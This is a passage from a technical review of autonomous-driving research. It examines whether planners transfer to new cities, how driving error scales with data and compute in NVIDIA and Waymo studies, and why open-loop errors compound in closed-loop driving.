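| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 77.8 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 36.8 |
| PLUTO | Imitation with added rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 59.5 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 40.3 |

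The imitation planners lost more than half their scores, so a large gap can arise even when appearance does not change. But PDM-Closed, which follows rules and uses no training data, also lost nearly half its score. The new scenarios are therefore harder as well as unfamiliar, with many more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's. PDM-Closed mostly failed by being too cautious, and covered only about half the distance the human driver did. The Diffusion Planner caused collisions in about a fifth of the scenarios.

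CaRL is the most interesting case for the first premise. It trained in simulations built from nuPlan, but it learned by trial and error, with rewards for progress, safety and comfort, instead of copying human paths. It kept 77% of its score, while the imitation planners kept about 40%. Both used driving data from the same place, so the training method made most of the difference. However, CaRL had an advantage because its reward closely matches the benchmark's scoring.

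The scores also depend on thresholds that Canevaro and colleagues loosened. Under nuPlan's usual rules, the human drivers scored only about 65 in the new cities, mostly because they lost points for safe manoeuvres. This shows that a scoring rule can also fail to transfer between cities. The benchmark therefore lets a car leave the drivable area by up to 3 m, where nuPlan allows 0.3 m. The change is reasonable, but scores from nuPlan and the new cities aren't strictly comparable as a result.

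### Sorting the causes

Some of the cross-city gap arises because planners remember the streets they trained on, which can also raise their scores within a single city. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene, so a planner can do well on them by remembering the street. They retrained three planners on a split that kept training and test areas apart within each city, and compared them with the originals on scenes that neither version had trained on. The retrained planners scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, almost entirely because of places that the originals' training drives had passed. Elsewhere, the two versions performed about equally. The original models could also draw the road beyond the cameras' view nearly as accurately as the road in front of them.

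Home-city scores are therefore too high, which makes every cross-city gap look larger than it is. When Poh and colleagues left Pittsburgh out of the training data, two planners lost about 11 points there. Memory of particular streets could account for much of this loss. Having a training drive pass the same spot raised one planner's Pittsburgh score by 13.4 points and the other's by 8.7. An earlier study by Löwens and colleagues found no loss for a third planner when Pittsburgh was left out, but its test included artificially re-rendered views, where memory may help less.

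**The side of the road** that traffic uses is the most obvious difference between Boston and Singapore, but there is little evidence that it matters most. nuPlan contains traffic on both sides, but traffic keeps right in all five cities in *Shift & Drift*, so the planners tested there lost points for other reasons. Mirroring the Boston recordings would be a simple way to isolate this cause, because traffic would keep left while everything else about the city stayed the same.

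The appearance of the streets probably explains much of the Swin planner's failure, because a new backbone removed most of that failure in the best case. But the two cities also differ in weather and lighting, and Naeinian and colleagues did not separate those effects from the appearance of the streets.

The size of objects can matter as much as their appearance. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, an early study of the problem, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) took a program that detects cars in lidar scans and moved it between five datasets. When trained on KITTI, a dataset from around Karlsruhe, the program scored 12.3 on Waymo's American data, compared with 67.9 when trained on the Waymo data itself. The score counts a detection as correct only if the predicted 3D box overlaps the true one by more than 70%. The German-trained program found most of the cars but drew boxes of the wrong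 size. Germany's best-selling car was a Volkswagen Golf about 4 m long, while America's was a Ford pickup about 5 m long.

Replacing the predicted sizes with the true ones raised the score to 63.0, which closes 91% of the gap. Wang and colleagues also tried a fix that needs no local recordings. They resized the cars in the German training data to match the American average and trained the program further, which raised the score to 49.4 and closed two-thirds of the gap. Using ten labelled American scenes gave a slightly higher score of 55.3. Most of what the German data lacked was therefore three numbers, the average length, width and height of American cars. These scores measure only detection, though, and a self-driving car that misjudges a pickup's length by a metre may still drive well.

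**Sensors** can't explain the nuScenes results, because the cars in both cities had identical equipment. Sensor differences do complicate comparisons between datasets. The same lidar program, trained on the sparse scans in nuScenes, scored 21.2 on nuScenes and 30.8 on Waymo's denser scans, so a better sensor more than made up for the change of place.

Differences in **road layout** can cause trouble even within one country. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, tested a planner in three unfamiliar parts of Aichi Prefecture in Japan. The largest sideways distance between its planned path and the line of the starting lane averaged 4.5 m on a research campus, 4.8 m in a suburb and 31.9 m in an open park. Unlike the park, the training areas all had paired lanes in opposite directions. Li and colleagues then rotated and bent the roads in the original training scenes,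 deleted some lane boundaries, and trained part of the planner further on the altered scenes. The park's average fell to 11.1 m without any data from the park.

That is good evidence that layout matters, but the test had only 24 scenes across the three areas, and its measure ignores bends in the route, so even a perfect path through a winding park would score badly. Local data also helped. In a separate test, training on 20 scenes from the suburb cut the average over all three areas from 12.4 m to 6.9 m.

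The behaviour of other road users is the hardest cause to isolate. Canevaro and colleagues reran their scenarios with the other vehicles following a simple formula that reacts to the car ahead. PLUTO's score rose from 36.7 to 63.0 and PlanTF's from 34.0 to 49.4. German drivers may behave in ways these planners hadn't learned to handle. But recorded vehicles also can't brake when a planner does something the original driver didn't, so some of the improvement may come from removing this flaw in the simulation. Canevaro and colleagues leave separating local driving habits from road layout and crowding to future work.

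None of these experiments measures how a model handles rare situations. The Singapore test drives that Naeinian and colleagues used last about 24 minutes in nuScenes and a little over an hour in NAVSIM, and the scenarios in *Shift & Drift* total about six hours. Canevaro and colleagues also excluded scenarios in which the recorded vehicle left the drivable area or made too little progress, which could remove cases where a driver edges around a flood or waits for a fallen tree to be cleared.

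The closest thing to a test of unusual driving is a set of scenes that Fang and colleagues chose because road users interact strongly in them. These scenes make up less than 5% of the Singapore test data, but they are not necessarily long-tail events, because strong interaction can also be part of everyday driving, such as at a busy junction. The Boston-trained SparseDrive had a displacement error of 0.84 m on them, lower than its average in any of the three districts, but its collision rate was 1.15%, more than twice its rate in the worst district.

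## Whether adding cities closes the gap

The second premise was that training on more cities removes the loss, even in cities that contributed no data. A direct test would hold data volume fixed and vary only the number of cities. Researchers might train one model on 100 hours from a single city, another on 50 hours from each of two, and a third on 10 hours from each of ten, then test all three in cities that none of them had trained on. If the total hours also grew, any improvement might come from more driving rather than more cities.

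No published study appears to have done this in full with cars. nuPlan's four cities would allow a small version, with up to three for training. Argoverse 2, a dataset from six American cities, would allow up to five. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) already provides ways to divide Argoverse 2 that keep Pittsburgh or Miami out of the training data.

### The closest experiment used sidewalk robots

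Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, came close to running the full experiment with small sidewalk robots. Their data came from an online game in which people steer real robots remotely, at 161 locations in 35 countries. They trained 21 models to imitate the players' driving, using different subsets of the data and excluding everything recorded within 95 km of the test sites. They ran each model three times on routes in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana.

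With the total fixed at 128 hours, the failure rate fell roughly as N^(−0.229), where N is the number of training locations, so doubling the number of locations cut failures by about 15%. More hours from the same locations made almost no difference, and the benefit seemed to have levelled off by two hours per location. Extra hours helped these robots much more when they came from new places, unlike in the invented example of cities A, B and C, where extra miles helped equally in an unvisited city wherever the company drove them.

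This is good evidence that diversity matters more than volume, and the trend showed no sign of flattening at 64 locations. But if the trend continued, halving the failure rate would take about 21 times as many locations, so a company with data from 50 locations would need more than 1,000.

Local data still helped. Robots using a model trained on 3,600 hours from 153 other locations went 64 m on average before their first failure. When Suomela and colleagues added 25 hours from each test location, the average rose to 123 m. With models trained only on the 25 local hours, it was 39 m, partly because those models tended to repeat the route in their training data regardless of where the robot was supposed to go.

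The robot failed every 64 m, which means it was failing at ordinary navigation. Its most common failure was leaving the route, for instance by taking a wrong turn at an intersection. The experiment therefore supports the second premise for common situations, at least on sidewalks, but can't show whether data from more places helps with rare ones.

### Adding the test city or adding other cities

Most results that seem to favour multi-city training come from models that also trained on the test city. For example, *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) trained AutoBot, a small motion prediction model that forecasts where other vehicles will go, on 30,000 samples from each of three datasets separately, and then on all three together. The errors below are roughly the distance in metres between a vehicle's actual position after six seconds and the nearest of six predictions, plus a small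 penalty for low confidence in that prediction.

| Trained on | Tested on nuScenes | On Argoverse 2 | On Waymo's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.38 | 4.48 | 6.88 |
| Argoverse 2 | 4.67 | 2.90 | 5.07 |
| Waymo's data | 4.42 | 4.04 | 3.22 |
| All three | 3.25 | 2.80 | 3.13 |

The model trained on all three datasets is the best on every test. On nuScenes, its error is 26% lower than that of the better of the two models trained elsewhere. But a model trained on nuScenes alone gets most of that improvement, and adding the other two datasets reduces its error by only another 4%. On the other two tests, the further reduction is about 3%. Feng and colleagues don't train a model on two of the datasets and test it on the third, which would have been a better test of the premise.

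Training on more data from elsewhere reduced error, but not as much as training on local data. When AutoBot trained on Waymo's full set of 1.8 million samples instead of 30,000, its error on nuScenes fell from 4.42 to 3.73, still above the 3.38 it reached with 30,000 local samples. AutoBot may be too small to benefit fully from so much data, but MTR, which has 40 times as many parameters, also did better on nuScenes with 32,000 local samples (2.86) than with Waymo's 1.8 million (3.10). Some of this gap may come from differences in how the datasets record maps and vehicles rather than from differences between the cities.

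Feng and colleagues also broke down MTR's errors on nuScenes by difficulty. They compared the model trained on nuScenes alone with one trained on all three datasets in full, which together are more varied and about 63 times as large. Error on right-hand U-turns, a rare manoeuvre with many more examples in the combined data, fell from 8.13 to 2.98. But error barely changed in the scenes with the least predictable behaviour, where extending a vehicle's past motion misses by 50 to 100 m. It fell from 4.25 to 4.20, though there are probably few such scenes, so these two figures may be noisy.

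A more recent paper, *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026), makes a stronger claim for diversity. Jaiswal trained models to predict how traffic scenes develop, each on 63,000 scenarios. Training on nuPlan alone gave an average prediction error, or "surprise", of 0.273 on Argoverse 2 scenes from Miami and Austin. Training on a mixture of nuPlan and Argoverse 2 lowered it to 0.228. However, about three quarters of the mixture must have come from Argoverse 2, because Jaiswal drew it at random from a pool with roughly that proportion. The mixture therefore added data from the test cities as well as diversity. The comparison also counts nuPlan as "one geography", even though it covers four cities on two continents. Surprise scores are also hard to compare between models, because each model's error is measured in features that the model itself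 learned.

The Pittsburgh experiment by Poh and colleagues may be the closest to a fair test of the premise for cars. The planners that lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh had kept about nine tenths of the training data, and they lost less than one point in the other three cities. Three cities were therefore not enough, although a planner with no cameras or other sensors also lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh.

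Some of that loss probably came from lacking memory of particular streets, which data from other cities can't supply. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, removed the cameras from a planner that scored 93.7 on NAVSIM, and its score fell to 72.9. When they gave the camera-less planner a memory of places from the training drives, it scored 91.1. On nuScenes, Poh and colleagues trained SparseDrive in both Boston and Singapore but tested it on streets it had not trained on. Its displacement error was 25% higher than under the usual split of training and test data, and its collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%.

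The choice of cities probably matters as well as the number. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, measured the similarity of 24 driving datasets and found that it strongly predicts how well a model transfers between them. Training on two cities that resemble a new one might therefore help more than training on twenty that resemble only each other. Model design also matters. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (2025) found that models generalised better between Argoverse 2 and Waymo's data when they represented paths as polynomials.

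### Methods that need less local data

Three recent methods try to prepare a model for a new city without collecting a large set of human driving data there. The table compares each with a model trained on local human driving. The first four rows give displacement error, and the last gives the share of simulated trips that succeeded.

| Method | What it uses from the new city | Without the method | With it | With local human driving | Loss recovered |
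|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityGen, Singapore to Boston | Unlabelled images | 1.045 m | 0.984 m | 0.871 m | 35% |
| RoCA, Boston to Singapore | Nothing | 0.904 m | 0.791 m | 0.544 m | 31% |
| RoCA, same move | Unlabelled images | 0.904 m | 0.711 m | 0.544 m | 54% |
| RoCA, same move | 15% of the labelled data | 0.904 m | 0.561 m | 0.544 m | 95% |
| NOMAD, Boston to Singapore | Map, speed limits, traffic density | 42% | 87–94% | 55% | More than all |

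These percentages aren't comparable between methods, because the planners and tests differ.

### CityGen changes how the streets look

*CityGen* turns labelled Singapore scenes into images in the style of Boston. For each scene, it projects the lane lines and the 3D boxes around vehicles and pedestrians into each camera's view. A vision-language model writes captions for unlabelled Boston images, and an image generator fills in the projected outlines to match one of these captions. Because lanes and vehicles stay where they were, the original labels still apply. The driving models train first on these synthetic images and then on the real Singapore ones.

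The method recovered about a third of the lost planning accuracy. The synthetic streets look like Boston but keep Singapore's road layouts, with traffic on the left, so this improvement can't come from learning Boston's layouts or traffic rules. Using Singapore captions instead raised planning error to 1.169 m, which is worse than using no synthetic images. Unfamiliar appearance therefore seems to cause part of the gap.

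The size of the remaining gap is less clear, because the comparison model trained on all of nuScenes, which has more than twice the data of the Singapore part, and had probably trained on many of the Boston streets in the test. This matters most for marking out the road from above, where the Singapore model scored 43.5, CityGen 50.8 and the comparison model 76.0. Poh and colleagues found that testing on new streets in the same cities cut SparseDrive's mapping accuracy by 59%, so much of the remaining 25-point gap could come from the comparison model having memorized Boston's streets.

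### RoCA compares new scenes with known ones

*RoCA* adds a "codebook" of driving situations to an existing planner. The codebook has 112 groups of 64 entries, and each entry pairs a numerical summary of a situation with a path from recorded human driving. For a new scene, a statistical method called a Gaussian process finds the most similar entries and blends their paths. It also estimates the uncertainty, which is higher when the scene resembles none of the entries. During training, the planner learns to match both the blended path and the human one. In a new city without recorded human driving, the planner can learn from the blended paths alone.

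With SparseDrive as the planner, this extra training in Boston reduced the error in Singapore from 0.904 to 0.791 m without any Singapore data. Using unlabelled images from Singapore reduced it to 0.711 m. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on labelled Singapore driving, reduced it to 0.544 m, and RoCA with the same labels reached 0.492 m. In the move from Singapore to Boston, RoCA without labels (0.688 m) did nearly as well as ordinary fine-tuning with them (0.671 m).

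The results with a small amount of labelled data are more informative about the long tail. RoCA selected the 15% of Singapore samples it was most uncertain about, and training on those alone brought the error to 0.561 m. The Singapore part of nuScenes has about 12,400 training samples, recorded at two per second, so 15% of it is only about 15 minutes of driving. That little driving on ordinary streets is very unlikely to include rare events such as a flood or a loose horse. If training on it recovers nearly all the lost accuracy, the loss came from common features of Singapore, such as its layouts and its side of the road.

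RoCA chose those samples from the full set, however, so a company would still have to record all the driving and save only on labels. Some of the improvement may again come from memorizing streets. The training method also mattered a great deal, since ordinary fine-tuning on 15% of the data, chosen in the same way, only reduced the error to 0.793 m.

RoCA's results with a second planner, VAD, are harder to interpret. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the labelled Singapore data reduced VAD's error only from 1.245 to 1.193 m. Training with RoCA in Boston alone reduced it slightly more, to 1.178 m. Either missing local data caused little of VAD's error in Singapore or the fine-tuning worked badly, and the paper doesn't show which.

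### NOMAD practises on the map

NOMAD, the method in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, starts with a model trained to imitate drivers in Boston. The researchers then build a simulator from Singapore's lane map, place vehicles at random, and give each one a destination. Copies of the same model drive all the vehicles and learn by trial and error. A vehicle gets 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Another penalty keeps the model close to its original, human-like behaviour.

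This practice raised the share of trips on which the Boston model reached its destination in Singapore within nine seconds from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on which version of the model the researchers chose. Most of the improvement came from learning where the roads go. Trips on which a vehicle left the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, and trips with a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

The map's role in closing the cross-city gap explains only part of NOMAD's advantage. A model that imitated 3,200 recorded scenes from Singapore succeeded on only 55% of trips there, about 13 percentage points more than the model that learned from Boston drivers. NOMAD beat the Boston model by at least 45 points, so most of its advantage must come from correcting weaknesses that imitation has in either city, at least with so little data.

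But the local map mattered. The same kind of practice in Boston improved the Boston model's driving in Singapore, but the model remained well behind NOMAD. A model with both demonstrations and practice from Singapore did only slightly better than NOMAD. So once a model could practise on the local roads, recordings of local drivers added little.

The test was easier than real driving in several ways. The model received exact positions instead of camera images, and copies of it drove the other moving vehicles. The practice and test roads came from the same Singapore district, so the model may have learned particular streets. The researchers also estimated speed limits and traffic density from recorded Singapore traffic, although a company could get both from other sources.

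A lane map contains no floodwater, fallen trees or police officers directing traffic, so a model that practices on it can only learn to handle a city's permanent features. The researchers acknowledge that their adapted models may still fail in "real-world long-tail events".

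## How driving error falls as data grows

The third premise was that error falls predictably as data grow. To test it, researchers train the same kind of model on larger and larger datasets, measure each model's error, and fit a curve through the results. The usual choice is the power law with an error floor introduced earlier, written here as

y = e + b·x^c

where y is the error, x is the hours of training data, e is the floor, and b and c are fitted constants. Because c is negative, the term b·x^c, which is the part of the error that more data can remove, shrinks as x grows. If c is −0.4, doubling the data removes about 24% of that part. The effect on the total depends on how much of the error lies above the floor. When the floor makes up nine tenths of the error, the same doubling lowers the total by only 2.4%.

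An error floor is hard to detect in small datasets, because a curve still far above its floor looks much like one heading for zero. A company that fits the formula too early will therefore tend to overestimate how much error will fall with more data.

### Ten datasets, from 16 to 8,192 hours

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured how driving error falls as data grows at the chipmaker NVIDIA. They used ten datasets, each twice the size of the one before and containing all the smaller ones. The largest held 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. About 36% of the driving was on motorways, 25% on wet roads and 5% on snow or ice.

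All the test drives were on streets absent from the training data. The researchers divided the map into cells about 50 m across, grouped all recording sessions that shared a cell, and put each group entirely into training, validation or testing. This rules out memorization of particular streets, which Poh and colleagues found contributed to NAVSIM scores. But the test streets may be in the same cities as the training streets, because sessions from different parts of one city can belong to different groups. The researchers also deliberately kept the mix of roads, daylight and weather similar in training and testing. The curve therefore describes ordinary driving on new streets in conditions like those in the training data. It also can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more varied data, because the larger datasets almost certainly covered more streets as well as more hours.

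In this simple model, an image network called ResNet-18 processed a single picture from the front camera. A second network combined the result with the car's current motion and a navigation command, such as an upcoming turn, and planned one path for the next three seconds. The displacement error at the end of those three seconds fell from about 1.55 m with 16 hours of data to 0.912 m with 8,192 hours.

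Naumann and colleagues also checked whether the curve could predict the benefit of more data. They fitted it to the results up to 2,048 hours, then used it to calculate how much data the model should need to match the errors it reached with 8,192 hours.

| Manoeuvre | Share of the driving | Error with 4,096 hours | Error with 8,192 hours | Hours predicted for that last error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
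| All | 100% | 0.936 m | 0.912 m | 4,793 |
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.903 m | 0.880 m | 4,931 |
| Turns | 5.2% | 1.793 m | 1.731 m | 2,789 |
| Lane changes | 3.0% | 1.583 m | 1.543 m | 10,000 |

The predictions were too optimistic for everything except lane changes, and turns needed almost three times as much data as predicted. Error fell smoothly, but a company that planned its data collection from the curve would have collected far too little data to reach its target.

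Between the smallest and the largest dataset, error fell by about 40% for lane keeping and turns, but only by about 30% for lane changes. Rarity alone can't explain the difference, because turns are nearly as uncommon as lane changes. Neither is rare enough to belong to the long tail, since lane changes make up 3% of the 8,192 hours, or almost 250 hours. Naumann and colleagues left corner cases out of their analysis, so their curves don't show how error falls for a flooded road or a loose horse.

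### How much improvement remains

Naumann and colleagues then fitted the formula to all ten datasets, with the errors rescaled so that the largest is 1:

y = 0.543 + 1.358·x^(−0.396)

At 8,192 hours, x^(−0.396) is 0.0282, so the formula gives a total error of 0.581. More data could remove 0.038 of that, and the remaining 0.543 is the floor. If the formula is right, even unlimited data would reduce this model's error by only 6.6%, from 0.912 metres to about 0.85 metres.

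For a smaller improvement of 1%, y has to fall to 0.5755. Solving the formula for x gives about 12,400 hours of data, 4,200 more than the model had. The table compares the published estimates with ones calculated this way from the published parameters. They differ slightly, probably because of rounding.

| Improvement | Extra hours, as published | Extra hours, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 4,000 | 4,200 |
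| 3% | About 29,000 | 29,800 |
| 5% | 273,000 | 289,000 |
| 6% | Not given | 3.6 million |

These numbers depend heavily on the floor, which is uncertain. Fitting the five smallest datasets gives a floor of zero, fitting the eight smallest gives 0.81 m, and fitting all ten gives about 0.85 m. If the rescaled floor were 0.52 instead of 0.543, a 5% improvement would take about 33,000 more hours instead of 289,000. The final fit may be too pessimistic, because the last doubling of the data reduced the error by 2.6%, while the fitted curve gives only 2.0%.

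The training schedule may also have flattened the curve. To save computing power, Naumann and colleagues trained for 20 passes through the smallest dataset, four through the 4,096-hour dataset and two through the largest. The last doubling of the data therefore did not increase the amount of computing, and the model might have learned more from the largest dataset with more passes.

The 0.85 m error floor applies to a particular model with particular inputs, and a better model can have a lower one. In the same paper, Naumann and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50, which raised the whole model from 18.4 to 31.5 million parameters. The larger model matched the smaller one's best error with about 3,000 hours of data, or 63% less. The reduction was 64% for lane keeping, 68% for turns and 78% for lane changes. Much of the slowdown in improvement therefore came from the smaller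 model's limited capacity rather than a shortage of data.

Adding cameras facing left and right helped less. The average error barely changed, but at 512 hours the error on lane changes and turns was 4–5% lower. The average shows little of this improvement because lane keeping makes up more than nine tenths of the driving.

Other predictions of this kind have been more accurate. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) describes a nine-billion-parameter model that generates driving video. The model's error came within 3.6% of a prediction made before training, based on models at most an eighth of its size. But this model doesn't drive, and a 3.6% margin would be large for a planner that has only 6.6% left to gain.

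### Waymo's 447,000 hours

In a similar study at Waymo, Baniodeh and colleagues used about 55 times as much data. They had 447,000 hours of manual driving by Waymo's safety drivers, more than NVIDIA's model would have needed to improve by 5%. Much of the driving was on busy streets in cities such as San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and the average speed was about 12.5 miles per hour.

Waymo's model takes in the lines of the road, the state of the traffic lights and the movements of nearby road users over the past five seconds, but no images. It predicts how up to eight road users, including the car itself, will move over the next eleven seconds. The model builds each prediction from a fixed list of small movements, as a language model builds a sentence from a fixed vocabulary, and gives every possible next movement a probability. Its error measure, cross-entropy, is high when the model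 gave a low probability to the movement the road user actually made.

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with between 0.9 and 118 million parameters, on seven computing budgets to find how best to split each budget between a larger model and more training examples. The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the best number of examples in proportion to C^0.44, where C is the amount of computing. With ten times the computing, the best model would therefore be about 4.3 times as large and train on about 2.8 times as many examples.

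The best driving model was also about 50 times smaller than the best language model for the same computing budget, which left more of the budget for data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a great many examples to learn less common behaviour. This fits Liu and Feng's argument that ordinary examples drown out rare ones, although nobody has tested whether it explains the difference in model size.

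Error fell as a power law of computing power, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results much better than one that keeps falling toward zero. Some of the remaining error must be unavoidable, because two drivers in the same situation may do different things and no model can predict which. Some could also come from the study's design. Many training examples overlap, because a new one starts every 1.5 seconds within the same 30-second recording, and the model receives only a basic description of each scene. Baniodeh and colleagues consider these two limitations, along with the limited size of the dataset, the most likely causes. They leave the effect of the geographic mix to later work.

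The study describes no test in a held-out city, which is a large gap for the question of new cities. Error might have fallen partly because the model became more familiar with the places where Waymo already operates. The study's main curves also increase model size and dataset size together, so they don't show how much another thousand hours of driving data would help by itself.

In a smaller experiment, Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of other road users and found that they predicted the Waymo car's movements reasonably well. Ten miles of watching other road users was worth two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers. A fleet could therefore get more out of each mile by learning from the traffic around it in a new area, and perhaps from rare events that happen to other road users. All the recordings came from Waymo's own cars, however, so the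 experiment doesn't show whether recordings from other sources would work as well.

### Better scores without better driving

The fifth premise was that lower measured error means fewer failures on the road. Both companies tested part of this premise in simulators and got different results.

Naumann and colleagues tested their models on two simulated stretches of highway with little traffic and measured how far the car drove before it left the drivable area. The distance increased with more data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at around 1 km, even though the fitted curve gives a further 16% fall in displacement error between 256 and 8,192 hours. Using a larger planning network didn't help. Naumann and colleagues note that Zheng and colleagues had found a similar early plateau.

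Baniodeh and colleagues gave each model some extra training in following a route, then ran it through 30-second scenarios. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible plans, chose one close to the average of the rest with some preference for making progress, and followed it for a tenth of a second. A scenario counted as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures kept falling as computing power grew, along a curve much like the one for error. They caution that the range of computing power they tested is too narrow to establish a power law.

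| | NVIDIA | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 16 to 8,192 hours | 447,000 hours in the full dataset |
| What grew | Data | Computing power, with model size and data in balance |
| Input | One camera image | Road lines, traffic lights and five seconds of movement |
| Output | One path | Probabilities for many possible movements |
| Simulated task | Keeping to the lane on two highways | Varied scenarios, chosen to be interesting |
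| Failure | Leaving the drivable area | A collision, or far more or less progress than a human |
| Result | No improvement after 256 hours | Failures kept falling |

Baniodeh and colleagues attribute the weak connection that earlier research found between open-loop and closed-loop results to comparing models with different designs. Their Waymo study kept the design fixed and changed only its scale. The comparison by Wang and colleagues fits this explanation. Among seven planners with different designs, the one with the smallest displacement error, 0.73 m, had the second-worst closed-loop score, while the one with the best closed-loop score had an error of 0.92 m. But Naumann and colleagues also kept the design fixed while they added data, and their open-loop and closed-loop results still diverged, so the plateau needs another explanation.

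The simulator's images are one possible explanation for the plateau. NVIDIA's model was trained on real photographs but tested on artificial images, while Waymo's received the same kind of road lines and positions in both settings. If the artificial images impaired the driving of NVIDIA's model, the extra data might still have improved its driving on real roads. Naumann and colleagues made their training images more like the simulator's, and the plateau remained, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

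The measures of failure differ too. Waymo's measure counts a car as failing when its progress differs greatly from a human's, and the model is trained to drive like a human. Results on this measure should therefore improve somewhat as imitation gets better, even if collisions don't become rarer. Baniodeh and colleagues combine the three kinds of failure in their curve. NVIDIA's measure depends less on the training, but the test covered only two quiet highways, which is very narrow.

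A measure can also favour caution. SafeDrive had the best collision score and the third-best PDM score of the eight planners that Wang and colleagues compared on NAVSIM. It came only fifth in the closed-loop simulator, largely because it drove too slowly. Progress scores predicted the closed-loop ranking much better than collision scores did. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends testing any planner both on real recordings and in a simulator where other traffic reacts.

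### How small errors compound

The most general reason for a gap between the two kinds of test is that errors can build up. Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while its situation resembles the human recordings. After the first mistake, it drives badly for the rest of the trip because the recordings contain no examples of how to recover. The probability of a mistake during a trip of H steps is about ε·H, and on average half the trip is left when the first one happens. The expected number of bad steps is therefore about ε·H²/2.

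A 30-second scenario with ten steps a second has H = 300 steps. If the error rate per step, ε, is one in 10,000, an open-loop test would average 0.03 bad steps per scenario, because it puts the car back on the human path after every mistake. A closed-loop test would average about 4.5, or 150 times as many. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no learning method can keep errors from growing with the square of H in the worst case.

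Steering can be worse still, because it is continuous and a small deviation can lead to a larger one. In an invented example with ten steps a second, a deviation of 1 cm that grew by 2% at each step would be 7 cm after ten seconds and 3.8 m after thirty. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such exponential growth can occur even in systems where disturbances normally die out on their own. Their result covers any imitator that turns each situation smoothly into a single action, however it learned from the recordings. When actions come from a fixed list, the growth is at most polynomial.

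The two companies' models differ in this way. NVIDIA's model turns an image into one continuous path, while Waymo's chooses from a list of movements. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that their list helps limit compounding errors. But the theorem concerns specially constructed problems, and it doesn't show that keeping to a highway lane is one of them.

Compounding also can't fully explain a plateau. In the simple calculation above, halving ε halves the number of bad steps, so closed-loop driving should keep improving as open-loop error falls, even if it starts out much worse. Driving would stop improving if the extra data made the model better on the human path but no better at returning to it. This is plausible for NVIDIA's model, because people rarely drift towards the edge of a highway and then correct themselves, so another thousand hours of good driving would add few examples of recovery.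 Naumann and colleagues propose adding recordings or simulations in which the car returns to the middle of the lane.

### Teaching a planner to recover

Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, tested a similar remedy. They trained camera-based planners to imitate an automated expert in the CARLA simulator, then tested them in closed loop on 220 short routes. The expert's recordings contained hardly any drift from the middle of the lane, so during training the researchers shifted the planner's internal view of the scene by up to 0.75 m sideways, rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees, and adjusted the correct path to match.

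The planner completed 34% of the routes without this change and 57% with it. With the change, it also left the lane and hit fixed objects less than a fifth as often. Open-loop displacement error fell only from 1.47 m to 1.43 m, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have seen almost no reason to make the change. The benefit is probably smaller for models that imitate people, since human drivers wander within their lanes and provide some examples of recovery. Simchowitz and colleagues found that ordinary imitation also works much better when the expert's behaviour varies in this way.

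Holtz and colleagues got a similar result by giving the planner less detail. Their vision network divided the surroundings into 10,000 cells, and the planner seemed to base its actions on distant or irrelevant ones, perhaps because it had memorised landmarks. Removing cells at the sides and merging the rest into 375 larger ones raised the success rate from 36% to 57%, but the open-loop error again changed by only 0.02 m.

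Holtz and colleagues also found that a plateau can depend on how the planner represents choices. They trained two versions of their planner on five datasets, each about twice the size of the last. One version produced a single plan, as NVIDIA's planner does. Such a planner tends to average between options, so if half the drivers in the recordings pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into the obstacle. The other version used diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it into one of several plausible plans. The single-plan version improved more slowly after about 8,000 scenes, while the diffusion version kept improving at the same rate up to the largest dataset.

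This probably explains part of the disagreement between NVIDIA and Waymo, because Waymo's model also represents several possible futures. But the single-answer planner in CARLA kept improving, only more slowly, whereas NVIDIA's stopped improving. The inability to recover, the artificial images or the narrow test may account for the rest. To find out, researchers could train NVIDIA's model with a diffusion planner and examples of recovery, then repeat the highway test at each of the ten dataset sizes.

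### What a model notices before a crash

Improvement from imitation levelled off in another simulator too, after far fewer hours of driving. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained one model to imitate drivers in Waymo's public dataset and another by reinforcement learning in simulation. Neither model used images. The imitation model's closed-loop results approached a plateau after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or about 50 hours of driving. The reinforcement-learning model used at most 10,000 scenes, but it collided and left the road much less often than the imitation model and covered 99% of the distance to its goals.

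This result fits the account of compounding errors, because practice exposes a model to the consequences of its own mistakes and recordings of good drivers can't. But the rewards also train the second model for something other than copying people, so the comparison can't show how much of its advantage comes from practising recovery.

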